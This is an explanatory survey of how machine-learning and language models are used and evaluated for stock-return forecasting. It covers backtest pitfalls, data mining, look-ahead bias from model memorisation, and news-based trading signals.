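| Equal money in each share | 119% a year (Sharpe ratio 6.5) | 26% (1.7) |
| Money in proportion to company size | 27% (1.0) | 5.8% (0.2) |

When the simulation weights stocks by company size and delays trading by one day, the return is too small to distinguish from zero. Weighting by size moves money towards large companies, where it is harder to profit from forecasts. Without the delay, the simulation trades at the same closing price the model needs to make its forecast, which would be difficult in practice.

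Closing prices can also make a backtest show profits that nobody could have earned. Suppose dealers will buy a small company's share at $9.90 and sell it at $10.10. If an investor sells in Monday's last trade and another buys in Tuesday's, the closing price rises 2%, from $9.90 to $10.10. But an investor who bought on Monday would have paid $10.10 and gained nothing. A backtest of a model that predicts a rebound after every fall will include many of these false gains. Mai doesn't measure how much of the 119% comes from them, but waiting a day removes most of them, along with any real rebounds that last only a day.

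Mai calculates that trading costs of 5 basis points per trade would also cut the 119% return to 69% if every holding were replaced daily. By the same arithmetic, a cost of about 12 basis points would eliminate the return, and small companies' shares often cost far more than that to trade.

His monthly version is less impressive but more believable. It earned about 13% a year with a Sharpe ratio near 1, and it still earned about 10% after he removed the smaller half of all companies.

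### Can a very large model time the market?

Predicting the whole market is harder than ranking shares, because each month adds one observation instead of several thousand. Gu, Kelly and Xiu had some success by adding up their forecasts for individual shares. Timing the S&P 500 this way gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for holding the index.

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that a model can forecast better when it has more parameters than observations. This contradicts the usual advice to use few parameters when data are scarce.

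Their best-known test began with 15 predictors, such as interest rates and the market's dividend yield. From these they made 12,000 new predictors, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted combination of the 15, and then fitted a regression to only 12 months of returns. Countless sets of coefficients fit 12 months perfectly, and the method picks the set with the smallest coefficients. With more predictors, the coefficients can be smaller, which acts like a penalty on large coefficients even though the researcher hasn't added one. The resulting strategy for moving in and out of the US market performed well on later data. An earlier abstract of *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* attributed this largely to a "remarkable ability to predict recessions".

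Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, has a more mundane explanation. When predictors outnumber observations, the forecast from such a regression is always a weighted sum of the returns in the training window:

forecast = w₁ × last month's return + w₂ × the return before that + … + w₁₂ × the return 12 months ago

The weights depend on how closely conditions in each past month resemble conditions now. With thousands of these random predictors, the similarity between two months comes to approximately

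similarity = e^(−2 × distance²)

where distance is the gap between the two months' values of the original 15 predictors. A month at a distance of 0.5 has a similarity of 0.61, and one at a distance of 1 has 0.14. Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so the most similar months are nearly always the most recent. The model ends up buying when the market has lately gone up, an old strategy called momentum. When the predictors become volatile, the distances grow, the weights shrink and the strategy moves out of the market. This tends to happen before recessions, so it can look like foresight.

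Nagel tested whether the model had learned momentum from the data by altering the historical returns so that gains tended to reverse. A model that learns from its data should have switched to betting on reversals, but this one kept the same positive weights on recent returns and lost money relative to its risk. He also scrambled the predictors in a way that removed most of their information about returns but kept their slow movement and changing volatility. The strategy's abnormal returns hardly changed.

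Nagel describes other criticisms of the result. Berk objects that no investor could have earned the published Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 random draws of the weights. Buncic averaged the forecasts across draws before scoring them and found that performance no longer rose with complexity. Fallahgoul derived limits on learning that rule out finding complex relationships in so few observations.

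In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or evidence. They answer Buncic by arguing that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model, which seems fair. That doesn't address Nagel's experiments, though, because he used so many predictors that the order of averaging hardly matters. They also discuss how complex models learn from small samples and distinguish a model's nominal number of parameters from its effective complexity. Kelly works at the fund manager AQR as well as at Yale.

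Both sides can be partly right, because a theorem about complex models can hold even if its most striking example was a momentum strategy. Nagel says that the method works as intended, and that with decades of data it would search history for periods like the present. But his test with altered returns is hard to dismiss, and it makes the 12-month result poor evidence that a model can learn to time the market from a year of data.

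Portfolios of individual shares offer more data, and researchers studying them now debate which complex models to use. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares a dense model, which spreads its weight over all its predictors, with a sparse one that selects among them. With 180 months of data, the sparse model had the lower Sharpe ratio at 180,000 predictors (1,000 per month of data) and overtook the dense one only with even more predictors.

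### Models trained on other kinds of data

Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM are time-series models pre-trained on large collections of number series, such as electricity use and road traffic. People use them to forecast series that were not in the training data. If all series shared the same patterns, the models might work on share prices too.

*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) tested both on daily share returns over 23 years. Without further training, the models predicted the direction correctly between 48.3% and 51.0% of the time, depending on the model and set-up, and their out-of-sample R² was negative in every case. Training them further on returns left the R² negative and moved Chronos's accuracy to between 50.0% and 50.3%. In some set-ups Chronos Mini, one of the smaller versions, produced better portfolios than the largest. The poor results aren't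 surprising, because traders remove any pattern in share prices as regular as the daily peaks in electricity demand, which persist however many people forecast them.

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) runs a narrower test on five US shares, including Apple and Amazon, with data up to February 2026. It compares pretrained models with neural networks trained separately on each share, and its baselines include a forecast of zero return. Five shares are too few to test how well the models rank shares, which is the skill needed to build a long-short portfolio, and all five belong to companies already known to have become giants.

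At the other extreme, Mousavi's *Slimmed down AI models are best at forecasting market trends* describes a model from Bayes Business School in London with one equation and a few predictors, such as interest rates and valuation ratios. The model measures returns and predictors relative to benchmarks such as inflation or the risk-free rate. For one-year returns on the S&P 500 since 2020, its error was about 30% lower than when forecasting with the historical average, and for five-year returns it was half as large. It also predicted the market's direction correctly every time.

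That is a large improvement, but it comes from a tiny sample. Someone who predicted a rise in every calendar year from 2020 to 2025 would have been wrong only about 2022. The period also contains only one non-overlapping five-year stretch. The result supports using simple models when data are scarce, but it can't show that this model will keep working.

### A thousand useless signals

Every result so far comes from somebody choosing what to test and what to publish. To judge a signal, researchers usually compute a t-statistic, the average return divided by the uncertainty in that average. For a portfolio's return above the risk-free rate,

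t-statistic ≈ Sharpe ratio per year × √(number of years)

A useless signal will have a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction about 5% of the time. By convention, researchers treat a result at that level as a discovery. If they test 1,000 useless signals, they should expect

1,000 × 0.05 = 50 false discoveries

If you test 1,000 independent useless signals, the highest t-statistic will typically be about 3.2. Over a ten-year backtest, that means a Sharpe ratio of about 1, which looks impressive.

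Even when some signals are real, most discoveries can be false if real signals are rare. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 signals work and the test detects 80% of those. The researcher makes 40 true discoveries and about 48 false ones from the other 950 signals, so more than half of the discoveries are worthless.

Software can now run such a search on a scale that no human team would attempt. LeCompte's *Complete Finance Research by LLMs?* describes how Novy-Marx and Velikov (2024) generated 31,460 candidate signals from company accounts and kept 17,074 after checking for duplicates and poor data. If all of those had been useless, about 850 would still have passed a single test at the 5% level. Novy-Marx and Velikov applied stricter tests, including whether known factors could explain the returns, and 183 signals passed. Further checks cut the list to 96.

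Language models then wrote three complete papers about each of the 96 signals, 288 in all. Each paper included a name for the signal, an economic hypothesis and citations to earlier research. This undermines an old defence against data mining, which is to trust a signal only if there is a good reason for it to work. Thinking of a reason used to take some effort, but a language model can supply three for any signal after seeing the results.

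*Beyond Prompting* (Huang and Fan, 2026) describes an AI agent that invents signals from prices and trading volumes, tests them, and uses what it learns to invent more. The paper reports a return of 54.81% a year and a Sharpe ratio of 2.75 for the combined signals. To guard against data mining, Huang and Fan test the signals on later data, adjust for multiple testing and require an economic rationale for each signal. The first two are much stronger safeguards than the third. Even the later data protect the investor only if the agent and the people running it don't revise the signals after seeing how they did.

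The simplest statistical remedy is to require a higher t-statistic. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, proposed a threshold of 3 for new signals, which would reduce the expected false discoveries from 1,000 useless signals to about three. The Bonferroni correction is stricter. It divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so that the chance of even one false discovery stays below 5%. The required t-statistic is then about 4.1 for 1,000 tests and about 4.7 for 17,074.

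A high bar also rejects real signals. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 2.7 after 30 years. It would clear a bar of 3 about 40% of the time and a bar of 4.7 less than 3% of the time. Many researchers therefore control the false discovery rate instead, accepting that, say, 5% of their discoveries will be wrong on average. They usually rank the signals from strongest to weakest and set a lower bar for each successive one. With 1,000 signals, the strongest must be significant at the 0.005% level and the 20th at the 0.1% level. They then accept every signal down to the lowest-ranked one that clears its own bar.

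All of these corrections require an accurate count of the tests run. If an agent tries 5,000 signals overnight and its owner reports only the best, with a t-statistic of 3.5, that signal passes the threshold of 3, even though the best of 5,000 independent useless signals would typically score about 3.7.

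## Testing a language model on the past without letting it remember the outcome

Counting tests correctly doesn't help if the forecaster has already seen the outcomes. Mai could keep the test years out of StockGPT's training data because he built the model himself. Most researchers use a language model that a company such as OpenAI or Meta has trained on text from every year up to its training cutoff. If they ask it to forecast share prices in 2015, splitting their own data won't remove what the model learned from articles written in 2016.

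On July 28, 2020, for example, Eastman Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its shares rose roughly 318% during the next day's trading, and the press covered the surge for months. A model trained on that coverage learns to associate the company, the loan and the surge. If a researcher later shows it the loan headline and asks whether the news is good for the shares, it can answer "good" without analyzing the loan.

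Hindsight can also affect a model's answer even when the model has not memorized the exact outcome. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might classify the article as optimistic, while one whose training data cover the 2008 crisis might classify it as negative, even though the article itself contains no information from after 2007.

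Some tasks are mostly safe even if the model remembers the outcome. To identify them, Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. The answer wouldn't change when copying the revenue figure from a 2007 filing, but it would when listing the company's most important risks, because an analyst who remembers the 2008 financial crisis will choose different ones.

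### How much the models remember

Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured this memory in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023. In most tests, they gave it only the name of a data series and a date, and asked for the value. They also showed it undated front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal and asked for their dates.

| GPT-4o's answers | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
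|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation, average error | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.9% |
| Direction of the S&P 500's daily move | 80.6% right | 45.7% right |
| Month and year of the headlines | 90.4% right | 20.7% right |

A small error isn't always a sign of memory. The S&P 500 rarely moves far in a day, so a model can get close by repeating the previous day's value. When the researchers also supplied the two previous closing prices, the model's average error was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. The direction of the move is a better sign of memory, and with the same two prices the model got it right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after.

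A model can fail a recall question and still have memorized the answer. When asked for Apple's month-end share price without any context, GPT-4o was off by 36% on average. When given the two previous month-end prices, it was off by only 6% on average and got the direction right 84% of the time. Nobody could do that from two prices alone, so the model had the information even though the first question didn't bring it out. Similarly, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a model's internal numbers yield better estimates of economic and financial variables than its written answers do.

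Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that a backtest inside a model's training period can't measure forecasting skill. The model could be right because of skill or memory, and wrong because it lacks skill or is imitating what people believed at the time. They prove that its answers alone can't show which explanation is correct. Learning anything from such a backtest therefore requires added assumptions about how memory affects forecasts.

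### Telling the model to forget

Many researchers tell the model to ignore everything after a chosen date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in each quarter exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for quarters between then and its actual training cutoff. After the training cutoff its accuracy was 40%, though that covers only about half a dozen quarters. In *ExAnte* (2026), Liu, Wei and colleagues also find that models often use later knowledge despite an explicit cutoff in their instructions. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) examines the problem in macroeconomic forecasting.

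The instruction fails because it leaves the model's stored information unchanged. In late 2026, the benchmark paper *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed how misleading the result can be. It uses 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, covering economic figures, month-end share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Each question offers three or four answers. To measure knowledge, the benchmark leaves out every figure that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and gives rate rises, cuts and pauses equal weight. Guessing would score about 27%.

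OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76%. When the prompt also gave the current date as the last day of the month before the event, the share of answers containing a claim of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy fell only to 75%. For example, when the prompt gave the date as December 31, 2020, GPT-5 responded that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021 but correctly "predicted" $55.51, which a backtest would count as a successful forecast.

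Asking the model what it knows doesn't work either. With no date in the prompt, GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of all the facts, but it also correctly answered 61% of those it said it didn't know. If a researcher discarded every fact GPT-5 claimed to know and tested it on the rest, it would still get 75% right within the period its knowledge covers, compared with 33% afterwards. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, claimed to know slightly more than it did.

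### Asking only for the company and the date

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a paper they revised in June 2026, designed a test of whether memory gets into a model's forecasts. They give Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the shares closed up or down that day. The model has to reply "up", "down" or "unknown". Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers can read off the probability of each reply. They then define

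Lookahead Propensity (LAP) = P(up) + P(down)

A LAP near 1 means the model answers "up" or "down", and a LAP near 0 means it answers "unknown". For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the day of the surge, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999, although the query included no headline and didn't mention the loan. "Down" and "unknown" each had a probability below 0.00001.

A high LAP shows only that the model may have the outcome stored. To test whether this affects its forecasts, Gao and colleagues had the same model read 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 and rate each as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's shares. They then fitted this equation:

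next-day return = a × rating + b × LAP + c × (rating × LAP) + company and date effects + noise

If the ratings come only from reading the headline, they should predict returns equally well whether LAP is high or low, and c should be zero. The estimates were 0.141 percentage points for a and 0.162 for c (t-statistic 3.64). A one-step improvement in the rating was therefore associated with a next-day return 0.141 points higher when LAP was 0, meaning the model had no memory of the day, and 0.303 points higher when LAP was 1.

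| | 2012–2023, before the cutoff | 2024, after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Average LAP | 0.41 | 0.000007 |
| Effect of a one-step better rating, ignoring LAP | 0.209 points (t = 12.2) | 0.436 points (t = 6.5) |
| t-statistic of the interaction, c | 3.64 | 1.06 |
| t-statistic of P(up) − P(down) as a forecast, with no headline | 3.53 | 0.00 |

At face value, memory accounts for about a third of the effect before the cutoff. The average LAP was 0.41, so the interaction contributed 0.162 × 0.41, or about 0.067 points, to the overall 0.209. Gao and colleagues use the interaction only to test whether memory affects the forecasts, not to measure how much. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because their ratings still predicted outcomes in 2024, which couldn't have been in the model's training data.

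The proof behind the test assumes that surprises in returns are equally large whether LAP is high or low, which seems doubtful. Average LAP peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made share prices volatile, and the same news probably moved shares further that year whether or not a model remembered it. The 2024 result doesn't rule this out, because LAP varied by only a few millionths between headlines that year, so an insignificant interaction was likely under either explanation.

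The last row of the table is more convincing. There, the model was given a name and a date but no news. Before the cutoff, the difference between P(up) and P(down) still predicted returns, but only where LAP was above its median. Volatility can't explain how the model could tell which way a share moved.

Even so, LAP measures how readily the model answers, not its knowledge. Qian and colleagues found that the same Llama model's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. Some high LAP values from that period may be confident guesses.

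Gao and colleagues also tested forecasts of companies' investment spending from transcripts of earnings calls. The interaction was barely significant (t = 2.01), which makes sense because the average LAP was only 0.03. Tiny differences between P(up) and P(down) still predicted investment after the cutoff (t = 2.98), when the model could not have remembered it, which casts some doubt on the method. Presumably the model associates some companies' names with heavy spending in any year.

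### Testing after the cutoff

The surest way to keep a model from remembering the outcome is to test it only on events after its training cutoff, but this leaves a short sample. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years of post-cutoff data to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, and few people will still be using the same model by then.

Many studies backtest a model over a long period before its training cutoff, then check the result on a short period after it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this check is too weak to separate skill from memory. If a model calls 60% of months correctly in the backtest, luck alone typically shifts its score over the 20 months after the cutoff by about 11 points either way, so a later score of 55% would fit a forecaster with real skill or one with none. A drop in performance is also hard to interpret because the market may have changed.

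The cutoff can be uncertain too. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench*, which tests models on dated events, finds that many have several partial cutoffs, and that the date a developer states can be wrong by months or years. Most of the stated dates that Qian and colleagues checked were accurate or cautious. Llama-3.3-70B's was ten quarters later than the point where it stopped knowing the facts they tested. A stated date that is too late only rules out usable test data, but one that is too early contaminates the test with events the model may already know, so it is sensible to leave a gap of several months after the stated date.

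### Hiding names and dates

Another remedy is to mask the input by replacing names, dates and numbers with placeholders, so that the model can't tell which outcome to recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this to an earnings call from the furniture company Ethan Allen. The masked text described production bottlenecks, a large order from an unnamed place and a "number_f" percent rise in earnings. GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. It also recognised every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

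Masking whole economies seems to be no easier. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes a test in which the model gpt-6-luna had to identify the month from undated snapshots of economic conditions. It identified the exact month in 81% of queries and came within one month for 99% of the 147 months tested.

But a model that can identify the month won't necessarily use its memory to forecast. The same experiment checked whether the forecasts themselves relied on memory by comparing forecasts of changes in consumer confidence with the model's mistakes in recalling the actual figures. If the forecasts had come from memory, they should have contained the same mistakes, but there was no significant sign of this.

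Masking also removes information that an honest forecaster would use. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that this loss can do more harm than the look-ahead bias that masking is meant to remove. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT forecast better from masked headlines than from the originals, apparently because its general associations with the companies had been a distraction. A change in performance after masking could therefore come from removing memory of the outcome, useful information or a distraction.

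### Models that stop at a chosen date

A point-in-time model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They filtered web pages by the date a crawler saved them, excluding any page saved after a model's cutoff.

The models also needed examples of how to follow instructions, and Yan and colleagues had a modern language model write these. To keep later information out of the examples, they limited each one to words from its source document and a fixed list of words such as pronouns and conjunctions.

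The models rated 61,290 headlines about individual companies from 2014 to 2024. In the version without look-ahead, the model trained on data up to the end of each year rated the next year's headlines. In the version with look-ahead, the latest model rated all of them. A simulated portfolio bought shares of companies with good news and sold short those with bad news. The comparison included two other families of point-in-time models, the larger PIT-4B and ChronoGPT.

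| Model | Sharpe ratio without look-ahead | Sharpe ratio with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B, base version | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B, trained to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| DatedGPT, base version | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| ChronoGPT, trained to follow instructions | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| ChronoGPT, base version | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Removing look-ahead lowered the Sharpe ratio of five of the six models, but all five still had a statistically significant alpha. The two strongest lost only 4% and 12% of their Sharpe ratios, while the other three lost between 39% and 52%. This is good evidence that a model can get some useful information from headlines without knowing the future. It is weaker evidence that investors could make a profit this way, because the portfolio put equal amounts of money in each share and traded daily, the same set-up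 that made StockGPT's results look better than they were.

The gap between the two columns may not come entirely from look-ahead. Yan and colleagues estimate that the latest model's ratings add significant predictive power to the earlier models' ratings, and they attribute this to knowledge of the future. But two imperfect ratings of the same headline usually predict better together than either does alone, so a second model's ratings could add predictive power without any such knowledge.

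The gap could also be much larger for the models investors use, because DatedGPT has only 1.3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and small models store fewer facts. Qian and colleagues found that the point-in-time models they tested, including an early DatedGPT, scored near chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. DatedGPT also scores about 24% on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. If a strategy fails with DatedGPT, the reason may be that the model is too weak to carry it out.

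### Correcting the model as it runs

Training a large model again for every test date would cost far too much. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model unchanged and adjust its answers with two small ones. They train one small model on text to forget, such as news after 2010, and the other on text to keep. For any two possible next words,

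corrected odds = large model's odds × (keep model's odds ÷ forget model's odds)^α

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives "up" odds of 9 to 1 over "down" because it remembers the outcome. If the forget model also gives 9 to 1, the keep model gives even odds and α is 1, the corrected odds are 9 × (1 ÷ 9), or even.

In one experiment, Merchant and Levy asked Google's Gemma 3 to suggest acquisition targets for companies whose real deals it had memorised. The correction significantly reduced its use of those memories and hardly affected its score on a general knowledge test. In another experiment, they corrected a bias in the model's choice of airline shares by removing the influence of old reports, from 2014 to 2016. This shows that the method can change a model's preferences, but it doesn't test whether the method removes knowledge of the future.

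Someone has to collect the text to be forgotten, and the method can only target what that text covers. It is also sensitive to formatting. If the large model is about to write a company's name after "1." and a small model predicts a ticker symbol, the correction can become noise. The large model also still contains the information, so a cue that the small models don't recognise might bring it out.

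Scoring each forecast for signs that the model remembers the outcome, then discarding the suspicious ones, takes fewer resources. Roy and colleagues tried this with seven models, using statistical scores designed to detect whether a text was in the training data. The scores seemed to work very well until the researchers adjusted for differences between the models, after which they performed about as well as guessing. An earlier version of the paper had reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for the filtered portfolio. The researchers withdrew that result after finding, among other errors, that they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own.

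### Checking a claimed backtest

Published studies often leave out the details a reader needs to judge them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies, and the model's memory was a relevant concern in 16. None of those fully documented whether the model could have known the outcomes, and 11 reported nothing about it.

Suppose a vendor advertises a Sharpe ratio of 2 for the years 2015 to 2025, using a model whose training data end in June 2025. A buyer could make these checks in order, starting with the cheapest:

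1. Ask whether hindsight could change the model's answers. If it only copies figures from filings, look-ahead bias is unlikely, although the model could still fill in a missing figure from memory. If it rates news or picks shares, continue.

2. Get the exact version of every model involved and compare its training cutoff with the test dates. Here at least ten of the eleven years come before the cutoff, so the advertised ratio tells the buyer very little about skill. A stated cutoff can't prove that the remaining months are clean.

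3. Check when each input became available, including search results, revised figures and any notes an agent saved from earlier runs. This can rule out leaks through documents. It can't rule out leaks through the model's own memory, and neither can an instruction to ignore the future.

4. Ask the model for the outcomes, giving it only names and dates, and compare its answers with a simple guess such as the previous value. Success shows that memory could have produced the backtest. Failure doesn't show that the information is absent. If the model's probabilities are available, calculate LAP and test its interaction with the forecasts. A positive interaction suggests that memory is affecting them, though volatile periods could produce one too.

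5. Mask the inputs, ask the model to identify them, and run the backtest again. If it can identify them, the masking has failed. If it can't, it may still recognise the industry or the period, and any fall in performance could come from lost information.

6. Repeat the test with point-in-time models whose cutoffs come before each test date. If the strategy still works, it doesn't depend on knowledge of the future. If it fails, the buyer can't tell whether the original result came from memory or the replacement was too weak.

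7. Fix the model, the instructions and the trading rules, then test them on outcomes after the cutoff, preferably ones that haven't happened yet. This rules out memory, provided that nobody changes the system along the way. It doesn't rule out luck. Even if the vendor's true Sharpe ratio is 2, the last six months of 2025 give an expected t-statistic of only 1.4, and reaching 3 would take about two and a quarter years.

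## Forecasting returns from news and company disclosures

Language models can read the news, which isn't an input to models trained on prices and accounts. If share prices take hours or days to absorb that news, an investor who reads it quickly and correctly could profit. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, updated in October 2025. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 only on headlines published after its training cutoff, so its training data couldn't have included what happened next.

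### From a headline to a trade

The first step is to check when each headline was published. An investor can act on a 7 a.m. headline when the US market opens at 9:30, but a 10 a.m. headline comes too late for the opening price. A backtest that ignores this difference will trade on news that had not yet been published. Lopez-Lira and Tang therefore separated overnight headlines, about 82% of the total, from those published during trading hours. They also dropped headlines that mentioned a company only in passing, headlines that only reported a move in its share price, and repeats of news from the previous 90 days.

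Next, the model scores each headline. Lopez-Lira and Tang told GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and asked whether the headline was good or bad for the named company's share price in the short term. They recorded good news as +1, bad news as −1 and "unknown" as 0.

A company may have several headlines in a day, so researchers usually average the scores. Scores of +1, +1 and −1 average 0.33. The simulated portfolio then puts equal amounts of money into every company with a positive score and sells short every company with a negative one. With a finer scale, such as a probability between 0 and 1, researchers can rank the companies and trade only the highest and lowest.

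A model that scored the same headline differently each time would produce a poor signal. Wang (2025) gave three OpenAI models identical inputs 50 times and found that their answers to simple classification and sentiment questions hardly varied.

### Ways to score a text

The oldest method counts words from a fixed list:

score = (positive words − negative words) ÷ all words

Counting positive and negative words takes little computing power and anyone can check the result, but it ignores context. "Loss narrows" is good news that contains a negative word, and "liabilities" can be counted as negative even though it appears in every balance sheet.

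Another method turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then fit a regression that relates these numbers to the returns that followed past headlines, because the numbers alone don't show whether the news is good. The regression can capture how the market reacts to a type of news, even when the reaction is surprising, but it needs many examples.

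Asking a language model directly to rate news requires no data on past returns. In December 2023, one headline read "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback". A commercial news-analytics tool rated it positive for Humana, with a score of 0.65. GPT-4 rated it negative, because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover at a higher price. When Lopez-Lira and Tang used both sets of scores to predict later price moves across all overnight headlines, the commercial scores added no predictive power to GPT-4's.

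A language model can also measure how much of a document is new. Alpha Architect, an investment firm, summarises work in which Costello, Levy and Nikolaev used a model to predict the content of company filings, then compared new filings with those predictions. An investor who read only annual and quarterly reports would think the market reacts too little to them. Presumably this is because companies had already disclosed much of the content in the short reports they file between quarters.

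### What the 90% figure measures

Lopez-Lira and Tang's sample has 159,137 headline observations on 4,123 US companies, from October 2021 to May 2024. They split each price move into a first reaction and the drift that follows. For overnight news, the first reaction runs from the previous day's close to the market's opening, and the drift runs from the opening to that day's close.

On average, a $100 share with good overnight news opened at $101.27 and closed at about $101.35. One with bad news opened at $98.21 and closed at about $97.95. A portfolio that bought the shares with good news and sold those with bad news would have gained 3.06% a day from the initial price move at the open and 0.34% from the drift between the open and the close.

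| | Days with a gain from the first reaction | Days with a gain from the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight news | 93.3% | 58.1% |
| News during trading hours | 88.8% | 54.7% |

The study is known for its hit rate of about 90%, which comes from the middle column. No investor could have earned those returns, because capturing the first reaction to a 7 a.m. headline meant buying at the previous day's close, 15 hours before the headline came out. Investors could have traded the drift, but it was only about a ninth as large as the first reaction and moved in the predicted direction on little more than half of days.

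The 90% is the share of days on which a whole portfolio gained, so it also isn't GPT-4's accuracy on individual headlines. The overnight portfolio held about 69 stocks and sold short about 20, and a portfolio that size can gain on a day when many of its positions lose. If a forecaster makes 89 independent calls a day about moves of equal size and gets 58% of them right, most of the calls will be right on about 94% of days. Real share prices move together, so GPT-4 may have needed more than 58% accuracy to reach 93%.

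A portfolio based on FinBERT, a smaller model trained on financial text, had the right direction for the market's first reaction on 90% of days but lost money on the drift that followed. A model can recognise good news and still fail to recognise which news the market hasn't finished absorbing.

### Small companies and bad news

About three quarters of the drift came from bad news. The portfolio's short positions earned 0.26% a day before costs, and its long positions earned 0.08%. Company size mattered even more. A one-step improvement in GPT-4's score went with 0.09 percentage points of extra drift for most companies, but 0.49 points for companies small enough to fall in the bottom fifth of the New York Stock Exchange's size range. Among the largest third of companies in the sample, prices didn't drift after bad news.

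Forecasts that call for shorting small companies' shares are hard to profit from, because a short seller has to borrow the shares and these are often scarce or expensive to borrow. Lopez-Lira and Tang's cost estimates cover commissions and the effect of trading on the price, but not borrowing fees.

The strategy also trades heavily, with turnover of about 190% a day, counting both sides of the portfolio. At that rate, a cost of 10 basis points per round trip (a purchase and the later sale) would take 19 of the 34 basis points it earned. At 20 basis points per round trip, costs would take 38 and the strategy would lose money. Replacing only a quarter of the portfolio each day cut turnover to about 46%, but costs of 10 basis points still lowered that version's Sharpe ratio from 2.89 to 1.34.

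The type of news made a difference too. The table shows how far prices moved in the direction of GPT-4's score, in basis points.

| Overnight news about | First reaction | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings and revenue | 337 | −5 |
| Clinical trials | 309 | −11 |
| Healthcare conference appearances | 104 | 34 |
| Strategic partnerships | 93 | 4 |
| Share trades by company insiders | 71 | 26 |
| Dividends | 46 | 22 |

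The news that moved prices most left nothing to trade afterwards. The drift was statistically significant only for conferences, insider trades and dividends.

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices drift when news takes sophisticated reasoning to interpret, but some of their results don't fit this well. Dividend announcements are simple, and the older GPT-3.5 interpreted them about as well as GPT-4 did. The strategy also had a higher Sharpe ratio on simply worded headlines (2.32) than on complicated ones (1.47). A more ordinary explanation is that few investors watch for news such as a conference appearance, while thousands wait for an earnings report. If so, a model's ability to read a lot of news quickly matters more than its ability to reason about it.

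### Larger models and a shrinking profit

Lopez-Lira and Tang compared GPT-4 with eleven other language models and two embedding methods. The table shows some of the results for overnight news, before costs.

| Method | Days with a gain from the first reaction | Days with a gain from the drift | Sharpe ratio of the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% | 58% | 2.97 |
| OpenAI embeddings and a regression | 85% | 60% | 2.53 |
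| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 56% | 1.66 |
| MiniLM embeddings and a regression | 80% | 57% | 1.42 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 86% | 53% | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 | 55% | 53% | −0.11 |
| FinBERT | 90% | 48% | −0.33 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 66% | 48% | −0.43 |

Bigger models generally did better, and the smallest were useless for trading. But part of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 came from diversification. Their average daily returns were fairly close, at 0.34% for GPT-4 and 0.29% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's returns were more volatile because its forecasts identified only about six shares a day to sell short, compared with 20 for GPT-4.

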